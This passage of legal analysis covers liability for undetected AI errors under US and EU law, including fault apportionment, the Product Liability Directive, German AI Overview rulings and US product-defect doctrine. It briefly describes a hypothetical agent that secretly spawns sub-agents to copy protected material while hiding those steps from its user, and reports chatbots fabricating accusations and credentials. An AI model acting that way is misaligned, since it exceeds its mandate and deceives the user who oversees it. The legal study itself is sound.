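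Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators around the world have turned to human oversight in response to opaque AI. Tschider proposes moving liability from the people "in the loop" to the people outside it who made the design choices.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply similar reasoning to causation. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. Without telling her, the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that her failure to stop them isn't a superseding cause, which would break the causal chain between the developer and the copying, because it was a foreseeable result of the developer's decision to hide those steps. But if a user told the agent to get around access restrictions, they say, her instruction might be a superseding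 cause.

This seems right where the user couldn't see what was happening. A developer who kept a complete log hasn't disclosed much if reading it takes longer than doing the task would have. However, a user who ignored a short notice in the agent's final report would share the fault.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and AI contributions are sometimes impossible to separate. In such cases, it favours strict liability for businesses or no-fault compensation schemes over trying to identify the exact cause.

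### Dividing $100,000

If courts don't treat the user's mistake as a superseding cause, they often have to divide the loss. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong treatment for a patient, her doctor follows the recommendation, and she suffers a $100,000 loss. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer for poor testing, 30% on the hospital for using the system on patients it wasn't meant for, and 10% on the patient for giving the hospital false information about her medicines.

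Under comparative fault, the patient's claim is reduced to $90,000 because she was partly at fault. A few states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, which would leave her with nothing if she were at fault at all. Many states use a compromise that bars her claim only if her share of the fault reaches about half.

Separate rules determine how much she can collect from each defendant, and they matter most when one defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $90,000 from either one, and the one that pays can normally seek reimbursement for the other's share. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault.

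| Rule | Hospital's maximum | Developer's maximum | Patient receives if the developer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when one defendant is insolvent, because the other defendants must cover its share. In an extreme case, a hospital or law firm with 1% of the fault could have to pay almost all the damages because the start-up whose product it used has failed.

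### Where the blame for the AI goes

Courts can't assign a share of fault to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person, but jurors may still think it deserves one. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined whom people assign that blame to. They asked 199 people in the United States to judge two of four written cases each, producing 398 records. In one case, criminals cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

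Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (which in this study also stands for the developer). The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI at least once. Participants blamed it in almost 40% of records in the manuscript and data cases, compared with 10% to 16% in the other two.

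Three participants each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers show why the results depend on the measure.

| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more than their proportion | 25% | 30% | 45% |

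Blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%) if the deployer should take the AI's whole share, but in only 26 of 95 (27%) if a proportional increase in the victim's or user's share is acceptable. The higher figure assumes that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which is the point in dispute. In two of the four cases, the researchers had also written the facts so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, so participants could reasonably blame someone else. The lower figure is better evidence of a real bias, though it comes from people who answered alone online, without lawyers or other jurors to persuade them.

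If a juror moves the AI's share of fault to the victim, the victim's compensation falls. If the share goes to the user, the victim may still collect less, because individual users are often poorer than AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. To see whether jurors would manipulate such a rule, they taught participants one of several liability rules and showed them how their percentages affected the payments. Only 10 of 258 records then crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned about the threshold. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, while giving essentially the same reasons as before.

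The proposal wouldn't help in the 23 records where the extra blame went only to the victim. It would also expose careless professionals to the developer's share of the loss. That exposure is easier to defend for a large, insured hospital than for a solo lawyer.

Colorado has chosen a different rule for some discrimination claims. Its 2026 law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues report. The rule applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law, and only where the technology materially influenced a consequential decision about someone. It might help a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool, but it would not apply to an ordinary negligence claim over a missed melanoma or an invented citation.

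## How EU law treats a hidden AI error

In the European Union, the woman whose skin-cancer app missed her melanoma could sue the app's maker under the PLD without having to prove that the maker was careless. She would have to show that the app is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a type of harm the PLD covers. The maker could then raise a few defences. Whether she could have noticed the error matters mainly at the end, when a court considers if she was partly at fault.

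These rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). EU countries must turn its articles into national law, and courts can use its recitals, the introductory paragraphs, to help interpret those articles. Some of the most important passages on AI appear only in the recitals, so courts have some room to disagree about them.

### Product or information

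Under Article 4, software is a product. Recital 13 adds that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a user's phone or on a company's servers, and that their developers count as manufacturers. The PLD doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that software.

The PLD covers products but not services, and cloud software can be hard to classify as one or the other. The European Law Institute suggests asking who really uses the software, meaning who chose it, decides when to run it, enters the data, and is first to assess the output. The woman does all of this with her app, so the app is a product. When a hospital runs an AI system on a patient's tissue, the hospital is the user. The patient can bring a product claim against the developer, but the PLD doesn't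 cover the service the hospital provides. If the hospital wrote the software itself, it might be liable as a manufacturer, because Article 4 includes anyone who makes a product for their own use. The Institute is unsure whether courts would apply this rule when the software and the service are closely interwoven.

Information is not a product either, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (C-65/20) in 2021, under the previous directive of 1985. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper. Recital 13 of the PLD takes a similar approach to the content of digital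 files such as e-books.

An AI developer could argue that its system's answers are only information too. The European Law Institute rejects this argument when the system generates the content, and it gives two examples based on *Krone* to explain why. In the first, someone posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice on a social media platform and mistypes eight minutes as eight hours. The platform's AI system shows the post to a user, who follows it and injures her skin. The Institute would give the platform the same protection as a newspaper, because the system only displayed what a person wrote. In the second, the AI system composes the recipe itself from several sources and states eight hours. The Institute would hold the platform liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. It would also do so if correct recipes were available but the system had wrongly learned to select the one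 with the longest treatment time.

This distinction is sensible because a developer can test and change how its system generates or selects content but can't be expected to proofread everything other people write. The skin app is an easy case, since no person wrote the all-clear for this woman's mole. A chatbot that rewords the mistyped post and keeps the eight hours is a harder case, because the system generated the sentence but the person who posted the recipe made the mistake. A court could treat the answer as generated and then ask whether people may expect a chatbot to catch such a mistake.

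The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the Institute's distinction. Recital 13 excludes "information" without specifying whether a person or a machine produced it, so a developer could still win this argument.

### What makes the app defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what an individual user believed.

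The woman doesn't have to find a mistake in the app's code. The European Law Institute thinks that courts can look at how the software behaves and ask whether people may reasonably expect it not to pose such a risk. But it also notes that errors are constant and largely unavoidable in software, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect.

Lawyers still disagree about whether courts may weigh the cost of making a product safer against the benefits. Suppose an app misses 5% of melanomas and nobody knows how to build a better one. If courts may consider costs and benefits, the company has a strong defence. If they consider only public expectations, it could lose because people reasonably expected the app to miss fewer melanomas, particularly if its advertising encouraged that expectation.

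The woman's best argument on this point may be Article 7(2)(i), which concerns products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The PLD normally deals with products that are unsafe, not products that merely work badly. A silent smoke alarm doesn't start the fire, but recital 33 gives it as an example of a product whose failure to do its job can count towards a finding of defect. The skin app didn't cause the cancer either, but people use it to get treatment in time. The company would respond that the app offers only a preliminary opinion, and that even good alarms sometimes fail. The comparison defeats the objection that the app merely failed to help, but it doesn't prove that the app was defective, because the failure is only one of several circumstances considered under Article 7.

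If the company releases a version in 2028 that recognises pale melanomas, Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding the 2027 version defective for that reason alone. The woman could still use the company's tests of the old version to show that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

According to recital 31, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a notice that the app can make mistakes would not cure a defect. But Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's presentation and instructions, and the European Law Institute describes the role of warnings as not entirely resolved. An app that refuses to assess pale moles and sends those users to a doctor changes what they can expect from it, whereas a small general notice below an all-clear for a pale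 mole does not.

Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen users believing an all-clear. A 2020 set of software safety principles, which the Institute cites, goes further by treating people's foreseeable reactions, including automation bias, as part of how the software operates.

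### Proving a defect that nobody noticed

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. At the start she may have only an old screenshot and a biopsy result, while the company has the training data, test results and complaints.

Article 9 lets her request evidence from the company once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present complicated material in an understandable way. Recital 42 covers documents the company would have to create by compiling its existing records, such as a table of missed melanomas by type.

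Article 10 lists situations in which the court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How much it helps with a hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | A lot, but only if the company refuses to cooperate |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm | Defect | A lot, if a rule on testing, accuracy or logging applies |
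| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | Seldom |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A lot, once she has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Probably the most |

Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The European Law Institute points out that this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. If the app sent one user's result to another, the malfunction would be obvious. But a false all-clear looks the same as a true one, and even after a biopsy has exposed the error, it may not be obvious that the app malfunctioned, because it may have performed as well as any such app could and still been wrong about this mole.

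The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult suits hidden errors better. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity and says a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics or why they make causation harder to establish. But the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely.

Suppose the company advertised the app for every kind of mole, but its test records show that the app recognised 92 of 100 dark melanomas and only 50 of 100 pale ones. If the woman's melanoma was pale, she has good evidence that the app was probably defective. If the app recognised 92 of 100 in both groups, she has shown only that her melanoma was among the roughly 8% that the app misses. She would then need another argument, such as that 92% is too low for an app that tells people not to worry. Disclosure therefore matters more than the presumption,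 because without the test records she may be unable to show that a defect is likely.

The threshold may also differ between countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The PLD doesn't expressly allow such variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

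### When a person acted on the output

The woman must also connect the defect to her injury. Late treatment is a typical result of a cancer app that misses cancer, so once she has proved the defect, the court should presume the causal link. The company could rebut that presumption by showing that the melanoma was already untreatable when she uploaded the picture, or that she had already decided not to see a doctor when she opened the app.

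More fundamentally, the company could argue that the app didn't cause the harm at all, because she was the one who decided to stay at home. The European Law Institute explains that the PLD doesn't settle this. National laws use different tests, such as whether the harm was foreseeable or direct enough, and EU law accepts them as long as they don't undermine the PLD's effectiveness. The company's argument seems weak for an app whose only function is to advise people whether to see a doctor, because it is easy to foresee that users will follow that advice. The argument is stronger when a professional weighed the output against other evidence before deciding.

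If a defect and another person's carelessness both caused the damage, however, Article 13 keeps the developer liable for all of it. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly clears a scan, a radiologist carelessly agrees, and the patient suffers a loss of €100,000. If the AI system was defective, its developer owes the patient the full €100,000, whatever the radiologist's share of the fault, so the patient doesn't have to sue the hospital or radiologist too. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

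### What the company can argue in its defence

The development-risk defence in Article 11 protects a manufacturer that proves the defect was scientifically impossible to discover. The standard in Recital 52 is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. The woman's inability to discover the error doesn't affect the defence. If researchers knew how to test an app on pale moles, the company can't use the defence just because it never ran that test.

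The defence concerns the defect and not each of its consequences, so a developer shouldn't be able to rely on it just because nobody could have predicted the particular wrong answer. A language model may invent a drug dose that nobody foresaw, but developers have long known that such models invent things. The defence would fit better if an AI system had a weakness that no existing test could reveal.

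The defence also weakens over time. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the product's release or while it was within the manufacturer's control, and a company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If researchers publish a way to find a flaw in 2029, a company that is still updating an app it released in 2027 will probably lose the defence for any harm that occurs afterwards.

Article 18 allows EU countries to remove the defence. They may keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. An app company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same error.

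Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software within their control, including updates. If an update makes the app worse at reading pale moles, the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the original version worked. It also can't avoid liability by arguing that the system learned the error on its own, because recital 32 keeps manufacturers liable for harm from products they designed to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour.

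The company can still argue that the woman was partly at fault, for instance because she ignored a bleeding mole. Recital 55 gives the example of a person who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Similarly, a court could reduce the woman's compensation if the company sent a correction and a clear message to see a doctor and she dismissed both.

Article 15 prevents the company from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to her, and recital 56 also rules out caps in national law. But if the app company bought its image-recognition model from a small software firm, it can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm for defects in the model, though the woman could still sue either of them.

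### Losses the PLD leaves out

The PLD compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The woman could claim her treatment costs and lost income, and also compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law provides it.

The rules for property and data are narrower. Suppose an AI coding tool introduces a hidden flaw that makes a laptop overheat and erases its files. If the owner used the laptop for both work and personal purposes, the PLD covers the laptop but not the files she used for work. If she used the laptop only for work, the PLD covers neither. She also has no financial loss from erased private photographs if she can restore them from a back-up free of charge.

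Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough on their own to support a claim. Article 2 leaves other national claims intact, so a client like Mrs Lacey, or an investor who lost money on a chatbot's bad advice, must rely on contract or negligence.

### From when and where

The PLD's start date of 9 December 2026 comes from a correction. According to Reed Smith, the original text would have covered only products released after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and it doesn't clearly cover software that people download or use online.

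An older app can come under the new rules if the company substantially modifies it. Recital 40 treats the modified product as newly available from the moment of the change, even if the change came from an update or from the AI system's continued learning. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the risk.

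Fixing a typing error in a 2025 app wouldn't meet this test, but replacing its image-recognition model might. Even a model that makes fewer mistakes overall could create a new hazard if it misses a type of melanoma that the old one recognised. The parties would probably argue about this in many early cases, and the company's own risk assessment would be important evidence.

Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national legislation when Reed Smith surveyed it in August 2026. Twelve other countries had drafts, and those of Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were due for adoption in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline can't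 simply sue a developer under the PLD. She would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the PLD as far as possible.

The time limits take some account of hidden harm. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product's release or last substantial modification, or within 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A woman who learns of her melanoma two years after the false all-clear therefore still has the full three years.

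### German rulings on false AI output

The PLD does not cover some kinds of damage, such as harm to a business's reputation, so victims depend on national law for these. German courts have begun to decide such cases, and some have rejected the argument that users should have checked the AI's output.

In January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher's name. The AI overview for that search answered yes and stated that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. The overview had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those businesses, and the first source cited, a law firm's article, wasn't about the publisher.

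Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a statement's author usually remains liable even if further research would disprove it. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

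The court distinguished the overview from ordinary search results, for which Google is liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google could compare its summary with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. If Google were not liable, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation. The court left open whether Google's duty to check began only with a complaint, because the publisher had complained in February and Google had still not checked.

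The ruling was an interim order to stop, not an award of damages, and German law doesn't require fault for such an order. Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management (2026). Google also repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand these as summaries of other people's websites and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes this reasoning as closer to the traditional European distinction between authors and intermediaries. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the legal claims were different.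 The Berlin reasoning is less convincing when the false statement appears on none of the summarized websites, because users who believe they are reading a summary have even less reason to suspect that the AI made something up.

A business can also be liable for a chatbot on its own website. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot called the two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although they did not hold those titles. The clinic's website had never made this claim, according to the judgment, which is available from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, much as the Canadian tribunal had done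 with Air Canada's chatbot. The clinic knows its directors' qualifications, whereas a patient can't easily detect such an error.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes two more rulings, both from September 2025. A Hamburg court applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that competition law could make a search company liable for AI overviews. He thinks the German courts are converging, although the Berlin decision goes against that trend. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may clarify the law if it hears an appeal in the Hamm case.

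### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive together with the PLD in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include losses that the PLD excludes. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that it had. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

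The proposal would have helped victims of hidden errors less than its name suggests. Recital 15 left out cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision. That would probably have excluded the woman with the skin app and the client whose lawyer relied on an invented case. The proposal would have been more useful to a job applicant whom a screening tool rejected automatically.

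On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

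The Product Liability Directive already covers an AI system that physically injures someone, so the phone charger is a poor example of the gap. The case for new rules is stronger for financial loss, discrimination and systems that cause harm before their release. The AI Act may well prevent some errors, but it isn't a compensation scheme. The Munich judges noted that it allows people to complain to a regulator and leaves other remedies to existing law.

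### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical AI products and systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A hospital could learn from such instructions that a cancer test is less reliable on certain tissue.

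Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the experiments with radiologists and other doctors suggest that even trained people will miss some errors.

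Most of these duties don't apply yet. A package of amendments in 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

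The delay also affects compensation. Once the duties apply, a patient who shows that a developer broke a relevant safety requirement can ask the court to presume a defect under the PLD. Until then, she has to show that the developer broke another safety rule, or rely on one of the other presumptions.

The duties also fit professional users better than consumers. The instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. A hospital must therefore be given the accuracy figures and must appoint someone competent to oversee the system. Neither duty helps the woman who photographs her mole at home.

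## How US law treats a hidden AI error, and how it compares

The United States has no counterpart to the PLD. An American woman whose skin-cancer app missed her melanoma would sue mainly under state law, so her chances would depend partly on where she lives. To win a strict liability claim, she would have to persuade the court that the app is a product and that it was defective. The company might also argue that the app's answer is protected speech. She could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product, but she would have to prove that the company was careless.

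### Charts, books and apps

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, though courts can include other things that people distribute and use in much the same way. Long before AI chatbots, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided how product law applies to wrong or misleading information.

*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Jeppesen, which publishes charts for pilots, had drawn the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings seemed to have the same scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. All the printed figures were correct, but the court still upheld the finding that the chart was defective, because pilots rely on the picture to take in the information at a glance.

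In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was following a Jeppesen chart. The chart accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure that the government had designed. The court held Jeppesen liable anyway, noting that the company could have detected the error and asked for a correction. By the same reasoning, the maker of a legal research tool could be liable for repeating someone else's mistake if it had a practical way to check for it.

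*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite result. Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might, like the compass, be a product.

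An app that identifies a mushroom from a photograph seems closer to the compass, because it gives the user a reading of the thing in front of her. A chatbot that writes a general guide to mushrooms is closer to the book. Even then, its developer differs from Putnam, which neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia.

Courts were slow to extend product liability law to software. Berbari and Laws, in *From Code to Courtroom*, write that judges usually classed apps and websites as services or ideas, and that statutes in Tennessee and Ohio still define products as tangible things. More recently, some federal trial judges have looked at the feature that allegedly caused the harm instead of asking whether the whole app is a product.

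The best-known example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A 14-year-old boy in Florida became attached to a fictional character on a chatbot app and killed himself after the character encouraged him to "come home". The court allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, including its alleged failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not claims about what the characters said. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review this distinction.

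*Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a Kansas case that Berbari and Laws also discuss, suggests that wrong answers from some systems do not belong on the content side of that line. Lyft approved a driver whose photograph did not match the one on his licence, and a passenger sued after the driver and an accomplice sexually assaulted her. The court allowed her product claim because the harm resulted from how the app verified drivers. The approval was a wrong output, and the passenger had no practical way to detect it. The all-clear for a mole is similar because the app's function is to classify pictures, even though the user receives the result as a sentence.

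The line is harder to draw for chatbots, because a lawyer can turn almost any complaint about an answer into a complaint about the design that produced it. For example, "the tool invented a case" becomes "the tool displays citations without looking them up". This seems legitimate when the claimant can point to a specific feature that would have prevented the error, but it is much less convincing when she can only argue that the model should have written something else.

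### Proving that the app was defective

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The Restatement (Third) favours the risk-utility test and normally requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that this makes liability for design defects resemble negligence. A victim of an AI error who sues under strict liability therefore often has to meet a standard close to negligence.

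California allows both tests. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer-expectation test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be. Jurors know that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, but they probably don't know how many melanomas a phone app should catch. This is a particular problem with undetectable errors, because users who know too little to notice an error also lack clear expectations.

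The woman would therefore probably need an alternative design, and a version of the app that flags doubtful results is promising. In the invented example from earlier, flagging 50 of 1,000 all-clears would lead doctors to seven of the ten missed melanomas. If each visit cost $200, users would pay $10,000 in total, or about $1,430 per melanoma found, which few jurors would consider too expensive.

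She would still need to show that the company could have built this version when it released the app. That is easier if the app already calculated a confidence score for each picture but didn't display it. But if the scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, flags based on them would not be a safer design.

She must also show that the flagging version would have helped her, because it would have missed three of the ten melanomas. An expert can test this by running her photograph through both versions of the app, whereas nobody can repeat Micallef's accident with a guard on the press. A chatbot may answer differently each time, so the expert would have to repeat the question. If the safer version flagged the answer in 800 of 1,000 runs, the claimant would have good evidence that it would probably have flagged hers. She would then have to show that she would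 have acted on the flag.

It shouldn't matter much if a company objects that a flag is a warning rather than a design, because the Restatement (Third) covers both. Withholding a verdict on a blurred picture changes an app's design, while adding "see a doctor" to the same verdict improves its warning. A claimant might even prefer to call the flag a warning, because some states would then presume that she would have followed it.

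### Treating the malfunction as the defect

Geistfeld wants courts to focus on how an AI system performs instead of how its developer designed it. Under the Restatement (Third), sellers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, meaning departures from the intended design. If an airbag opens under the physical conditions its manufacturer specified and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag hasn't departed from its design.

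AI developers often specify the safe outcome itself, such as avoiding a crash or blocking harmful content, so any failure to achieve it departs from what they intended. Read literally, the Restatement would make a developer who adds a safety goal strictly liable every time the system fell short of it, even if nobody could have done better. Geistfeld objects that this would penalise companies for trying to make their systems safer.

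He proposes returning to section 402A of the older Restatement, which he reads as a rule about products that malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. An AI system would count as malfunctioning if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of unavoidable risks don't expect perfection, so a single harmful error would not prove a malfunction.

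Suppose the skin app's maker tells users that it recognises 92% of melanomas. A user whose melanoma was among the other 8% could not claim a malfunction on that basis alone. But if the app recognises only half of pale melanomas and the company never disclosed this, it performed far worse on them than users had reason to expect. A malfunction claim suits hidden errors well because the claimant would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. She would still need the company's test records, and much would depend on whether a vague notice counted as an adequate warning.

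*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues instead for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under this approach, if the developer had trained the app on very few pale moles, the woman would not have to prove carelessness. But a court can hardly decide that data was inadequate without asking what better data the company could have collected, which is close to asking for an alternative design.

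Geistfeld also leads a project at the American Law Institute, the private body that writes the Restatements. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's aim as a set of principles, based on existing tort law, for assigning responsibility when AI causes harm. The Institute's council approved the project in October 2024, and its advisers were due to meet about a draft on 26 June 2026, according to the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The principles are still in draft, so Geistfeld's argument is his own and not the Institute's position. Even the finished principles will not bind courts, though most states adopted section 402A, which was not binding either.

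### When the loss is only money

Suppose a self-employed designer asks a chatbot about her tax return. It tells her to claim a deduction that doesn't exist, and she later pays $3,000 in penalties and interest. (The extra tax is not a loss, because she owed it anyway.)

Her loss is purely economic, so she would probably have no product liability claim in either system. The American rule against recovering such losses for negligence rests partly on a fear of unlimited liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for mere carelessness to a lender who had relied on their audit, because any number of strangers might rely on the same figures. A chatbot can spread one mistake even faster. If it gave the same wrong tax advice to 100,000 people and each lost $500, their losses would total $50 million.

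The rule has exceptions. The designer can sue for breach of contract if the company promised the tool would be accurate. Some makers of tax software promise to pay penalties caused by calculation errors.

Negligent misrepresentation, the type of claim Moffatt won against Air Canada, is another exception. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second), a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions can be liable for their financial losses. But the claimant must belong to a limited group for whose benefit the business supplied the information, and must have justifiably relied on it. Tax software sold to small businesses fits this description better than a general chatbot does. Detectability matters a great deal here, because relying on an answer is harder to justify if one could easily have checked it.

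### Platform immunity and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An AI developer would struggle to use this defence for an answer that its own system composed, since the law treats anyone who helped to create the information as a provider of it. The defence is stronger if a chatbot reproduces a passage from a website. Section 230 does not cover a company's own design decisions. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that an app's speed display had encouraged reckless driving to proceed, because the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

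The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. The judges in *Winter* worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage authors and publishers. In *Garcia*, the company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept this that early in the case. The defence deserves more weight for a political essay than for a drug dose, because people have an interest in hearing contested opinions but nobody benefits from hearing the wrong dose. American law also already holds professionals liable for careless advice, even though they give it in words.

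### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

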